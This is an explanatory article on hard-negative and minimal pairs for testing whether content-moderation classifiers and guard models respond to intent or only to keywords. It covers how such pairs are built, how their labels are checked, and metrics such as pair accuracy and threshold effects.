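# Hard-negative pairs in content-moderation evaluation: do classifiers read intent or keywords?

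## What is a hard-negative pair, and what is it meant to test?

A hard-negative pair is two texts for testing the software that platforms use to find harmful text. Both texts cover the same topic in much the same words, but only one breaks the platform's rules. For example, a pair might contain "Let's all go round to the referee's house tonight and egg his windows" and "Some people went round to the referee's house last night and egged his windows." The first recruits people to egg the house, and the second reports that it happened. A program that reacts only to words like "referee's house" and "egg" will treat the two alike, so it must get one of them wrong. Researchers build such pairs to find out whether a program responds to what a text does or just to its vocabulary.

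Hard-negative pairs test moderation classifiers, which give a text a harm score or a label that a platform uses to allow the text, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Some classifiers are lists of banned words, some are neural networks trained on labelled comments, and some are large language models prompted with the platform's rules. A guard model is a classifier that screens a chatbot's prompts or answers. Classifying a text is separate from deciding how to act on it. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard model from the company Astroware AI, the guard supplies a score and the surrounding application determines the response, so a consumer chatbot and a research tool can treat the same score differently.

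What turns a score into a decision is a threshold, the score above which the platform flags a text. The forum program Discourse has a plugin that shows how this works in practice. It sends each post to Perspective API, a Google service that returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and flags posts that score above a value the forum's administrator sets. The plugin's documentation gives the example of a friendly post, "I f*****g love you man", which the standard toxicity model flags at its default threshold and a second model, built for severe toxicity, lets through. (Perspective itself is about to become history: Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day.)

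A classifier over-flags when it flags benign texts and under-flags when it passes harmful ones. The false-positive rate measures over-flagging as the share of benign texts flagged, and the false-negative rate measures under-flagging as the share of harmful texts passed. Raising the threshold for flagging reduces over-flagging but increases under-flagging.

Plain accuracy, the share of all texts labelled correctly, can hide either error when harmful texts are rare. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a classifier's results on 4,000 reader comments from the Civil Comments collection. The classifier flagged 118 of 3,684 non-toxic comments and missed 120 of 316 toxic ones, giving 94% accuracy, a false-positive rate of 3% and a false-negative rate of 38%. The paper treats the near-equal error counts as a sign that the model isn't biased towards either error, but the rates are far apart because there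 were far fewer toxic comments. Its breakdown of the errors is more useful. The false alarms were political or emotional comments with strongly charged wording, and the misses were indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context. A classifier that relied on vocabulary would produce this pattern, but other causes might too, and an ordinary test set can't distinguish between them.

### From word filters to hard negatives

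The crudest moderation classifier is the word filter, which searches text for forbidden strings of letters. In April 1996, the internet provider AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. People still call this kind of mistake the Scunthorpe problem.

Matching only whole words would have let "Scunthorpe" through. So would a list of exceptions, which the New Zealand town of Whakatāne used in 2008 to get its name past its own public wireless filter. Neither remedy would have helped much in 2006, when a Manchester man's emails to the council about a planning application bounced because he had called a building an "erection". The filter had matched a whole word, but he was using it in a different sense. A harder case arose in February 2003, when a new spam filter at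 the House of Commons blocked messages about the Sexual Offences Bill, then before Parliament. The word "sexual" had its usual meaning, but the filter could not distinguish a debate about a law from an obscene message.

The Commons emails were hard negatives. In detection, a "negative" is an item the detector should leave alone, and a hard negative is a benign text that closely resembles harmful ones in topic and wording. "What should I do if my neighbour steals my parcels?" is a hard negative for a filter that looks for advice on stealing parcels. Real examples tend to involve professions that deal with harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists "accelerant", "pour pattern" and "ignition point" as terms that appear in questions about both committing and investigating arson.

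A hard-negative pair consists of a hard negative and a harmful text that matches it. In a minimal pair, the two texts differ only by the small change that alters the correct label. "Everyone should egg the mayor's car on Saturday" and "Nobody should egg the mayor's car on Saturday" are a minimal pair, whereas the referee texts above also differ in tense and subject. The change can involve more than one word. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) pairs a request for a printer that turns out passable "twenty pound" notes at home with the same request about "stage money". Across the paper's general pairs of harmful and harmless requests, the harmless version changes a median of seven words.

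Hard-negative pairs are meant to expose the keyword shortcut, in which a classifier judges a text by whether it contains certain words rather than by how it uses them. If "idiot" appears mostly in insults in the training data, the classifier may flag "I felt like an idiot when I locked myself out" and pass "You have the brains of a garden gnome". Moving the threshold does not fix the problem because the shortcut causes both over-flagging and under-flagging.

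To do better than keyword matching, a classifier has to pick up pragmatic cues, which are signs of what a speaker is doing with the words, such as urging, warning, quoting or generalising about a group. In "He called me a clown", the cue is "he called me", which turns an insult into a complaint about one. A keyword list would not include those words because they are so ordinary.

A hard-negative pair can test whether a classifier is sensitive to signs of intent in the text, though people often describe this more loosely as testing whether it reads intent. No classifier has access to the writer's mind, and somebody could type "Nobody should egg the mayor's car on Saturday" knowing that every reader of the forum will take it as encouragement. The correct label also depends on the policy. In one of Wu and Wei's datasets, the two halves of a pair contain identical content but come with different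 rules, and the content violates only one of them.

"Hard negative" has a second meaning in training. In testing, it is a difficult benign item, while in training it is a difficult contrasting item used to teach the classifier a distinction. A training negative need not be benign. In contrastive training, where a model learns to place texts of the same class close together and texts of different classes further apart, the negatives for a benign post are hateful posts. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) uses the term in this sense. It proposes a training method for implicit hate (hateful meaning without slurs, profanity or open threats) that seeks out borderline pairs, and it warns that focusing on difficult cases can amplify labelling mistakes and misleading cues, such as identity words that happen to go with one label. *HaloGuard 1.0* also uses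 hard negatives in training, but its hard negatives are always benign. They make up 602,769 of its 1.26 million records, a figure that describes the training data and is not evidence of how the classifier will perform on pairs from another source.

### One word filter, two tests

A word filter can do well on an ordinary test and much worse on hard-negative pairs. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90 of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 18 of the 900 benign ones, so its accuracy is 97.2%. On 100 hard-negative pairs where all 200 texts contain a word on its list, the same filter flags every text, and its accuracy is 50%.

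| | 1,000 ordinary posts | 100 hard-negative pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts flagged | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Benign texts flagged | 18 of 900 | 100 of 100 |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 50% |
| Pairs with both texts right | n/a | 0 of 100 |

The filter labels 972 of the 1,000 ordinary posts correctly, an accuracy of 97.2%. It flags every text in the pairs, so it is right about every harmful text and wrong about every benign one. Its accuracy on the pairs is therefore 50%, the same as random guessing would average. Its pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the classifier labels both texts correctly, is zero.

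The filter was the same in both tests. In the ordinary test, 108 posts contained a listed word and 90 of those were harmful, so a listed word was good evidence of harm. The other 18 were benign, and the filter misclassified all of them, just as it did the benign posts in the pairs. Those 18 made up less than 2% of the ordinary test, so the errors barely affected the overall score. The pairs, by contrast, contain only benign posts of this kind and their harmful counterparts.

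The two results therefore measure different things. A platform can use the result on ordinary posts to estimate how many mistakes the filter will make next week, provided that next week's posts are similar. The pairs show how the filter reaches its decisions, and therefore who will be affected by its mistakes. Those are the people who use listed words for harmless reasons, and the filter will flag them every time they do.

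### Where the idea comes from

Linguists used minimal pairs before computers processed language. A minimal pair is two words that differ in a single sound and thereby in meaning, such as "pat" and "bat", which shows that English speakers treat *p* and *b* as distinct sounds. Moderation research took its version from two papers on language processing in general, neither about harmful content.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews. A worker given a negative review, for example, had to make it positive while keeping it coherent and changing only what was necessary. In one review of a sports film, the "worst ever" scene became the "wildest ever", and three stars became eight. Such edits are called counterfactual because they show what the text would have been if its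 label had been the opposite. The researchers then trained a lexical baseline, a simple model that uses only which words occur, on about 1,700 of the original reviews. It correctly labelled 80% of the original test reviews and 51% of the rewritten ones, where guessing would give 50%.

Part of the reason lay in words that have nothing to do with a verdict. The model had learned to count "horror" against a film and "romantic" in its favour, since horror films in the data tended to get bad reviews. The workers had no cause to touch those words, so a rewritten review could praise a horror film and still carry the model's evidence for a bad one. BERT, a neural network that had already learned from a large body of text, dropped by only about five points on the same test. So the baseline's collapse proves that the original reviews allowed a shortcut, and it leaves open how heavily any given classifier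 relies on one. (The paper also used the rewritten reviews as training data, which is a separate question.)

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned the same kind of edit into a general testing method. People who know a dataset well, ideally those who built it, make small edits by hand to items from its test set, usually changing the correct answer. Each original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on that set if it labels every member correctly. For a set of two texts, one harmful and one benign, this is the same as pair accuracy.

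The team did this for ten datasets. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test items to 84.2% on the altered ones. To check whether the altered texts were simply harder or clumsier, the researchers took the test themselves, with nobody judging their own edits. They scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the altered reviews, so clumsy editing is unlikely to explain BERT's drop.

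Gardner and colleagues distinguish contrast sets from adversarial examples, which are nearly the opposite. An adversarial example alters a text so that the model's answer changes although the correct answer does not, as when someone misspells an insult to get it past a moderation filter. A contrast set alters the text so that the correct answer changes, as when a threat becomes a news report about a threat, and tests whether the model's answer changes too. HateCheck, a 2021 suite of test posts for hate-speech classifiers, later brought such contrasts to moderation.

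### Why easy benign items say little

When a developer wants to show that a classifier does not over-flag, the result depends largely on which benign texts they choose for the test. The word filter in the table raised 18 false alarms on 900 benign posts, a false-positive rate of 2%. If the developer added 9,000 arithmetic problems from a school textbook, the filter would pass them all, since none contains a listed word, and its false-positive rate would fall to under 0.2% without any improvement in the filter.

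Published evaluations include benign prompts that are easy to classify. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) presents HERALD, a moderator that tracks how a prompt's internal representation develops through the layers of a language model. On seven collections of benign prompts, its average accuracy was 98.6% to 98.9%, depending on the underlying model. It scored 100% on both GSM8k (school mathematics problems) and Codex (coding tasks), results the paper calls particularly notable. These scores are weak evidence of HERALD's ability, because a list of swear words would probably do about as well on arithmetic. HERALD scored lowest on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions to an assistant, which are closer to what people actually type. It wrongly flagged between 3% and 6% of those prompts.

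HERALD's results on XSTest are evidence about whether it follows keywords, but the 98% is not evidence either way. XSTest includes benign prompts with alarming words in them, and HERALD scored between 90.8 and 95.8 on it in F1, a measure out of 100 that counts both false positives and false negatives.

Easy items are still useful because they check whether a guard model wrongly blocks ordinary requests, such as a question about fractions. *HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes baseline false positives, which are false alarms on everyday requests, from boundary false positives, which are false alarms on benign requests close to a harmful topic. An average over both mostly reflects whichever kind of request the test contains more of.

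The same weakness can affect a whole dataset, including the harmful items. Wu and Wei trained probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input, on a range of publicly available safety datasets. On several datasets, a probe came close to a perfect score after only 32 labelled examples. They attribute this to the wording, which in many such datasets is enough to predict the label, so they built their own data from minimal pairs.

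## How are the pairs built and checked?

The benign text in a hard-negative pair takes the most work to write, because it has to stay close to the harmful text and still be plainly harmless. Suppose a test builder wants to know whether a classifier can tell encouragement to vandalism from talk about it. The builder first writes the harmful text: "The warden's van is behind the library. Someone should slash the tyres before he gets back." The builder then lists its trigger words, which are the words likely to make a classifier that follows keywords flag the text. Here the list is just "slash", or perhaps "slash" and "tyres" together.

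The builder then names the cue that makes the text harmful. Here it is "should", which turns a remark about tyres into a suggestion that somebody slash them. Changing only that word, to "could", gives the benign half: "The warden's van is behind the library. Someone could slash the tyres before he gets back." Both texts contain "slash" and have the same number of words, but the builder meant the second as a warning.

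### Where the two texts come from

Writing every pair from scratch like this is slow, and researchers have several other ways of getting the two texts.

| Method | What stays the same | What changes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates with slots | The sentence frame | The words in the slot, or one phrase of the frame | Hundreds of pairs repeat the same sentence |
| Human edits of real posts | Most of the post | The words that carry the cue | Editors fall back on the same few edits |
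| Texts written to fool a model, then edited | Most of the text | Whatever reverses the label | The set reflects one model's weaknesses |
| Retrieval of similar posts | The topic and some keywords | Everything else | Vocabulary still differs, and labels are doubtful |
| Twins written by a language model | The topic or the picture | Wording that the model chooses | The model's tone gives the label away |
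| Meme swaps | The image or the caption | The other half | The new half looks benign by itself |

A template is a sentence with gaps. Filling the gap in "Someone should slash [person]'s tyres" and "Someone tried to slash [person]'s tyres" with fifty different people quickly makes fifty pairs. HateCheck gets many of its test posts this way. The advantage is that the two sentences in a pair differ only in what the template's writer chose. But all fifty pairs reuse the same two sentence patterns, and a classifier that mishandles one of them will probably do so fifty times. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, had a related problem when their annotators kept entering hateful texts of the form "[Identity] are [negative attribute]". A model classified these easily once it had seen enough of them, and the team banned templates.

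Editing real posts keeps the slang and rambling that templates lack. Kaushik, Gardner and their colleagues edited film reviews this way, and the same method applies to abuse. The danger is that annotators fall into habitual edits, some of which change the wording in ways that reveal the label. Vidgen and colleagues list the edits their annotators commonly used to make a hateful text benign: changing the target, making the sentiment positive, negating the attack, and quoting or commenting on it. If an attack on black people becomes an attack on the local council, the benign text no longer contains an identity word, so a filter that searches for identity words will get the pair right. An added "not" also reveals the label if it appears mostly in benign halves.

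The dataset behind that list, Dynahate, combines editing with attempts to fool a model. Twenty trained annotators wrote its 41,255 entries over four rounds. In the first round they typed texts into a classifier trained on 11 public datasets and saw at once whether it had got them wrong. After each round the team retrained the classifier on the new texts, and the annotators then tried to fool the improved version. From the second round on, half of the entries, about 15,000, were contrasting versions of the other half. Annotators had to change as little as possible, keep each text realistic, make it clearly fit its new label, and vary their edits.

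The classifier misjudged 54.7% of entries in the first round and 27.7% in the fourth. Retraining probably explains much of the fall, but the two rounds also contained different kinds of entries. Annotators wrote every first-round entry to fool the classifier. Later rounds also included contrasting versions, which annotators wrote without seeing the classifier's answers.

Texts that fool a model show mistakes it actually makes. They are less useful for comparing models, because a set collected against one classifier over-represents that classifier's weak spots, and another may do better on it without being better in general.

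Retrieval builds pairs from existing posts. The builder takes posts that moderators removed and searches for similar ones that they left up. ModerationBench, a test for language models that apply a written policy, uses near-misses of this sort. Antypas, Sen and colleagues (2024) did something similar with tweets in *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media*. They compiled long lists of keywords connected with drugs, self-harm, abuse and other sensitive subjects, deleted ambiguous ones such as "snow", and searched for the rest. Annotators judged only 49% of the dataset's 8,000 tweets sensitive.

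Retrieved texts are authentic but not matched one to one, and the vocabulary of the two classes still differs. In the tweets that Antypas and colleagues collected, "suicidal" and "attempt" are among the words most typical of the self-harm class, while "depressing" and "triggering" are typical of the benign class. The researchers made sure that about half of the test tweets shared no search keyword with the training tweets, so that memorising keywords would help a model less.

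The benign labels may also be wrong. A post that moderators left up may be one that nobody reported. Paying annotators solves that problem, but the rule for combining their answers can still mislabel posts as benign. Antypas and colleagues counted a tweet as sensitive only if at least one annotator said yes and none said no, so a tweet that two annotators called sensitive and a third did not would count as benign. That is tolerable in a large training set, but in a hard-negative pair it would mark a classifier wrong for agreeing with the majority.

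A language model can write the missing half of a pair in seconds. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses generated twins for training, and SoftHateBench, a test of hostility without offensive words, also relies on generated text. But a model asked for something harmless tends to write something positive. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) needed benign captions for pictures from harmful memes. They asked a model for ten "short positive phrases" to match each scene and told it to condemn anything illegal there, and people then chose a phrase that fitted. The model was given a description of the picture but not the harmful caption, so the two captions need not share any words. A classifier could sort many of these pairs by recognizing uplifting slogans.

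The results show some sign of this. Models trained on the collection, called MuPHI, scored about 90 out of 100 on its own test items in macro-F1, which weights the harmful and benign classes equally. On other meme collections they averaged between 38 and 60, depending on the training method. A giveaway in the captions could explain the drop, but so could MuPHI's computer-generated pictures or its different range of harms. A baseline given only the captions would help separate these explanations.

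### Memes with one half swapped

With a meme, a builder can keep the words and change only the picture. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, give the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is an insult over a photograph of a skunk and a compliment over one of roses. The builder can also keep the skunk and change the caption to a remark about how skunks smell. They call the altered meme a benign confounder, which is a hateful meme made harmless by a minimal replacement of its image or text.

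The Facebook team started with more than a million images from public social media groups and ended with 10,000 memes, which they rebuilt using licensed stock photographs. They discarded memes containing slurs, since a slur is hateful whatever the picture. Annotators spent an average of 27 minutes per finished meme. Trying to build a pair also tested the image. If annotators could find no caption that made a hateful meme harmless, they knew the image was hateful by itself.

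A classifier that ignores the picture must give the skunk and rose memes the same label. In 2020, a text-only model scored 62.8% on the test set, the best model using both text and images scored 69.5%, and people scored 84.7%. Guessing would score 50%, because half of the test memes were hateful. A classifier that judged every caption perfectly could in principle have scored 80% without looking at an image, because only a fifth of the test memes were benign ones with a swapped picture.

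The caption swaps also had a fault. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) reports that annotators made most of the hateful memes benign by replacing the caption with a description of the image. A plain description therefore suggests that a meme is benign, whatever the image contains. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) describes 140 harder confounders that the challenge organisers later added in a second development set, all chosen because the model VisualBERT had misclassified them. VisualBERT scores zero on these memes because of how they were chosen, so its score doesn't show how hard they are for other models.

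Saha and colleagues recently scored models on pairs of memes that share either a picture or a caption. They measured the flip rate, which is how often a model's answer changed between the two memes, and the correct flip rate, which is how often both answers were right (the same measure as pair accuracy). They used 457 pairs from MuPHI, in which only the caption changes, and 1,050 from Hateful Memes, in which only the picture changes. Without extra training, the best correct flip rate was 35% on MuPHI and 25% on Hateful Memes. Guessing at random on each meme would give 25%. In almost every setting, the models changed their answer on fewer than half of the pairs. A training method that rewarded sound reasoning as well as the right label raised the correct flip rate by at most 5.4 percentage points.

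The models' written explanations suggest that the low flip rates have little to do with misreading the picture or the caption. One meme, a joke about counterfeiting, put "look like a million bucks" over a machine with hundred-dollar bills coming out of it. A model described the machine and the idiom accurately but treated them as unrelated and called the meme benign. Across six open models, an automatic judge found that at least 87.5% of explanations handled the picture and the text adequately, but only 52% to 76% identified what made the combination harmful.

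Sharma and Patil (2026), in *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, built a collection of 9,895 memes whose label depends on a small detail, and recorded whether that detail was in the text, the image or both. They also report results for models given only the text or only the image. On memes about harm, a text-only model reached 73% accuracy and an image-only model 71%, where answering "harmful" every time would give 53%. On hateful memes, the text-only model reached 63%, against 55% for always answering "hateful". Their own model, which used both text and image, reached 87% on harm and 71% on hate. The harm items are easier to solve from the text or image alone, so a high score on them is weaker evidence that a classifier has combined the two.

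### Checking the labels

The builder of the warden pair thinks that "Someone could slash the tyres" is a warning. To check whether others agree, the builder mixes the two texts in with many others and gives them to five annotators, who don't know that the texts form a pair or what answer the builder expects. Suppose all five flag the text with "should", but only three pass the text with "could", and the other two flag it as a hint that somebody should slash the tyres. The pair fails, because both texts could reasonably be flagged.

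The builder tries again with "The warden's van is behind the library. Someone tried to slash the tyres before he got back." All five annotators pass this version. It changes slightly more of the original than the edit with "could" did, but its label is clear.

Blind checking matters because people tend to accept an answer they have been shown. In Dynahate, the checkers saw each entry's label and marked it correct, incorrect or unrealistic. One person checked each contrasting version, while three to five people checked each original that had fooled the model. After finishing the paper, the team found that 18 of the 15,000 contrasting versions had the same label as their originals, so they weren't contrasting pairs. A program that compared the two labels would have caught all 18, but it couldn't catch a version whose recorded label is different but wrong.

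Researchers usually report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. For the original texts in Dynahate, alpha was 0.815 in the second round, when annotators invented their material. It fell to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth, when they modelled their texts on real hateful websites. The share of hateful entries that were implicit also rose, from 15% to 29%. Antypas and colleagues got 0.56 on real tweets labelled simply as sensitive or not sensitive. Builders who keep only the pairs on which everyone agrees get sound labels but lose many of the cases that moderators find difficult.

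### Checking for giveaways

Even when the labels are correct, a classifier may be able to tell the halves of a pair apart by features unrelated to intent. The simplest example is length. If benign halves tend to be longer, perhaps because editors added "I read that" or "he said", a classifier could score well from length alone. Punctuation, spelling, capital letters and the identity of the writer can have the same effect. Vidgen and colleagues found that a model did well on new texts from annotators whose earlier work was in its training data, and much worse on texts from other annotators. They responded by taking about half of each test set from annotators who had contributed nothing to the training data.

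For vocabulary, the standard check is the lexical baseline. A common version gives each word a weight and adds up the weights in a text, with a high total meaning harm. In the warden pair the shared words add the same amount to both totals, so they cancel out. Which text scores higher depends only on "should" and "gets" on one side and "tried", "to" and "got" on the other:

score(harmful) − score(benign) = w(should) + w(gets) − w(tried) − w(to) − w(got)

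The trigger word "slash" no longer helps a classifier tell the pair apart, as the builder wanted. But if the builder writes 200 pairs to the same plan, trains the baseline on 150 of them and tests it on the other 50, it will get nearly all of them right, because it will have learned to associate "should" with harm and "tried" with innocence. A classifier could then score well by following different keywords, even though the test was meant to expose keyword-following.

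The remedy is to write pairs in which the same words appear under the opposite label. "Someone should stop them slashing the tyres" is benign, and "We tried to slash the tyres and got chased off, so it's your turn tonight" is harmful. Once "should" and "tried" are as common in harmful texts as in benign ones, the baseline can learn little from them, and its accuracy should fall towards 50%. Both texts of a pair must also go into the same part of the split. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the baseline has been trained on a near-copy of the test text with the opposite label. Its accuracy may then drop below 50%, and the set will look harder than it is.

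A poor result on this check shows that giveaways exist but not which items to remove. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) is a procedure for removing them. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a set of common-sense puzzles, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested it more widely. AFLite first trains a language model on a small sample of the items and uses it to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers. Many times over, it then splits these items at random, trains a simple linear classifier on one part and predicts the labels of the rest. An item's predictability score is the share of predictions of its label that were correct. AFLite deletes the items with the highest scores and repeats the scoring until few items score above a set cut-off or the collection has shrunk to a minimum size.

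The model's lists of numbers contain much more than word counts, so AFLite removes more than the items that word counts can solve, although people sometimes describe it as removing only those. The procedure accepts any numerical description of an item, so a builder who only wants to remove giveaways in the wording can give it word counts instead.

Le Bras and colleagues applied the AFLite filter to SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a neural network similar to BERT, fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller size of the filtered training set accounts for little of the drop, since a random sample of the same size still gave 88.3%. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. The researchers acknowledge that the filter may delete items that are easy for legitimate reasons along with those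 that contain giveaways. A moderation test filtered this way could lose its plainest threats and make a classifier look worse than it is. If the test is made of pairs, the filter also has to keep or discard both texts together, because deleting one would leave the other without its partner.

### What the checks miss

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examines four benchmarks that use contrasting sentences to test for stereotypes, and suggests that many of the published pairs have faults more serious than a stray keyword. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test whether a language model finds a stereotyped sentence more probable than its partner. WinoBias and Winogender test whether a program links "he" and "she" to occupations according to stereotype. None of these benchmarks evaluates moderation classifiers, but the researchers expect many of the same faults wherever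 people build contrasting pairs to measure harm.

Four of the researchers drew up a list of faults and checked 100 randomly chosen tests from each dataset against it, or all 120 for Winogender. A single typing error disqualified a test, so they also counted the tests with no faults worse than basic ones, such as spelling mistakes, uneven sentence lengths or several changes at once.

| Benchmark | No fault found | No fault beyond basic slips |
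|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, between sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable from grammar | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needing world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Proofreading would have fixed few of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs tests, because their main problems were in what the sentences meant. The salmon in the paper's title comes from a StereoSet item that is supposed to concern race. It follows a remark about liking Norwegian salmon with a choice between an exchange student who stars in art shows and one who stars at football. A CrowS-Pairs item contrasts a Scottish horse with an American one. Another says that Vince had very little money because he was poor, or because he was rich, so a model can prefer the first version on logic alone. Crowd workers wrote these two benchmarks, which had the worst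 results, while researchers wrote the other two, which test pronouns. This fits the idea that tighter control produces cleaner pairs, although the pronoun tests are also a simpler task.

The checks on the warden pair would catch much of this. Matching length and style fixes the basic errors. Blind labelling exposes pairs in which both sentences are stereotypes or neither is, and annotators who can mark a text as unrealistic, as Dynahate's could, will catch sentences that nobody would write. A lexical baseline would reveal that CrowS-Pairs often uses "white" as the unstereotyped alternative. Blodgett and colleagues found it used in place of "poor" 18 times and "Jew" 12 times.

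Agreement between annotators does not help when the question is a bad one. Five people could agree that a sentence about a Scottish horse contains a generalisation, and the pair would still measure nothing that matters. To avoid this, test builders can define harm before writing any pairs and record which rule each harmful text breaks. Moderation tests have an advantage because a platform's policy gives each text a correct label, whereas Blodgett and colleagues complain that many of the stereotype tests have no clear right answer.

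Even sound pairs with clear labels may be poorly chosen. According to the critique, the benchmarks count every pair equally, regardless of how much harm is involved, and contain little analysis of which stereotypes they cover. The same could happen with the warden. Two hundred clean pairs about vandalism would pass every check in this section, and a classifier could get them all right while missing threats against people.

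## What can a score on pairs prove?

Suppose a test has 100 sound pairs, and a classifier flags 90 of the 100 harmful texts and 40 of the 100 benign ones. Five measures can describe how it did, three that depend on the threshold and two that use only the scores.

| Measure | Formula | Depends on the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | benign texts flagged ÷ all benign texts | Yes |
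| False-negative rate | harmful texts passed ÷ all harmful texts | Yes |
| Pair accuracy | pairs with both texts labelled correctly ÷ all pairs | Yes |
| Score gap | score of the harmful text − score of its benign partner | No |
| Share of pairs ranked correctly | pairs with a score gap above zero ÷ all pairs | No |

This classifier has a false-positive rate of 40% and a false-negative rate of 10%. Its pair accuracy could be anything from 50% to 60%. It can't be higher than 60%, because the classifier got only 60 benign texts right. It can't be lower than 50%, because the classifier made 50 mistakes, and even if each one spoiled a different pair, 50 pairs would be left. If mistakes on the two halves are independent, the expected figure is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. More generally, if H is the share of harmful texts labelled correctly and B is the share of benign texts labelled correctly:

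H + B − 1 ≤ pair accuracy ≤ the smaller of H and B

| Pair accuracy | Both right | Both flagged | Both passed | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 54% | 54 | 36 | 6 | 4 |
| 60% | 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 |

The highest pair accuracy in this table isn't clearly the best result. With the error rates fixed, each extra pair a classifier gets right comes with an extra pair it gets backwards, passing the threat and flagging its harmless partner. A word filter never gets a pair backwards if both texts contain the same listed words. Reporting all four counts shows how many pairs a classifier gets right and how many it gets backwards.

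In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) calculate the pair accuracy to expect from overall accuracy alone, assuming every text is equally difficult. With 150 of 200 texts right, pair accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 75%, and would be about 56% if errors fell at random. They propose reporting the probability that an equally accurate model would score no higher on pairs by chance. A model with 75% accuracy and 55% pair accuracy gets 37% on this measure, while one with 65% and 45% gets 93%, although both its accuracy and its pair accuracy are lower. The measure adjusts for overall accuracy but not for errors that fall mostly on one class. The classifier above would therefore tend to look inconsistent simply because most of its mistakes are on benign texts, which caps its pair accuracy at 60%.

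Pair accuracy may add little when a classifier is already very accurate. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models on HateCheck and on the film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' workers rewrote. Pair accuracy was always within 0.8 percentage points of what it would be if errors were independent, but the models made few errors, so there was little room for a difference. On pairs of a statement and its respelled version, one model's errors were highly correlated (0.55), but this raised its pair accuracy by only 0.7 points.

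### When the threshold is the problem

A badly chosen threshold can make a classifier look as if it relies on keywords. Suppose the harmful text in a pair scores 0.95 and the benign one scores 0.85. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags both, as a word filter would. But it has ranked them correctly, and a threshold of 0.9 would give both the right label.

Correct ranking doesn't guarantee a good threshold, though. If the texts in a second pair score 0.45 and 0.35, the classifier has ranked both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates both, so pair accuracy can't exceed 50%. A threshold of 0.9 passes both texts in the second pair, and one of 0.4 flags both in the first. To find out whether a new threshold would help, a tester should choose it on one set of pairs and measure pair accuracy on another.

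A change in scores can also be mistaken for better understanding. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested classifiers on 300 posts containing slurs, some of them reclaimed (used by members of the targeted group in a friendly or proud sense). After they added a note to the policy given to Google's guard model ShieldGemma saying that reclaimed language was not a violation, its F1 for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. However, the scores it gave both kinds of post had fallen, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so more of both fell below the fixed threshold of 0.5.

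Chance and Chang conclude that ShieldGemma got no better at telling the two apart. That may be slightly too harsh, since the average difference between them grew by 0.07. Comparing how well it ranked the posts before and after the note would show whether this mattered in practice.

A classifier could rank every pair that shares a keyword correctly while giving that keyword far too much weight. If the word "slash" adds 0.4 to the score of any text that contains it, both texts in a "slash" pair score 0.4 higher and the gap between them stays the same. Detecting the excess weight requires texts without the word.

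### Crossing trigger words with harm

A crossed design varies the trigger word and the harmfulness separately, which gives four kinds of text.

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| With "slash" | "Someone should slash the warden's tyres tonight." | "Someone tried to slash the warden's tyres last night." |
| Without "slash" | "Someone should make sure the warden's van never starts again." | "Someone should tell the warden his van won't start." |

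Hard-negative pairs usually cover only the top row. Two hypothetical classifiers do equally well on that row but differ on the bottom one. The figures show how many texts of each kind each classifier flags.

| | Harmful, with "slash" | Benign, with "slash" | Harmful, without | Benign, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 40% | 40% | 2% |
| Classifier B | 90% | 40% | 90% | 40% |

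Classifier A flags an average of 65% of texts with the trigger word and 21% of texts without it, a difference of 44 points. Its flag rates for harmful and benign texts also differ by 44 points, so the word affects its decisions as much as harm does. The word makes no difference to classifier B, which flags too many benign texts of every kind, perhaps because its threshold is too low. Over-flagging benign texts that contain a trigger word therefore doesn't prove that a classifier relies on the word.

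The harmful texts without the word must be as clearly harmful as those with it, or classifier A may miss them because they are vague. Annotators can check this by labeling the texts blind. A more direct test is to change one word at a time and measure the effect on the score, which researchers have done with commercial services.

Testers can also measure the effect of a word without choosing a threshold. An early measure, which the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes, takes the false-positive rate for texts containing each word, finds its distance from the overall rate and adds up the distances:

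Σ |FPR − FPR(word)|

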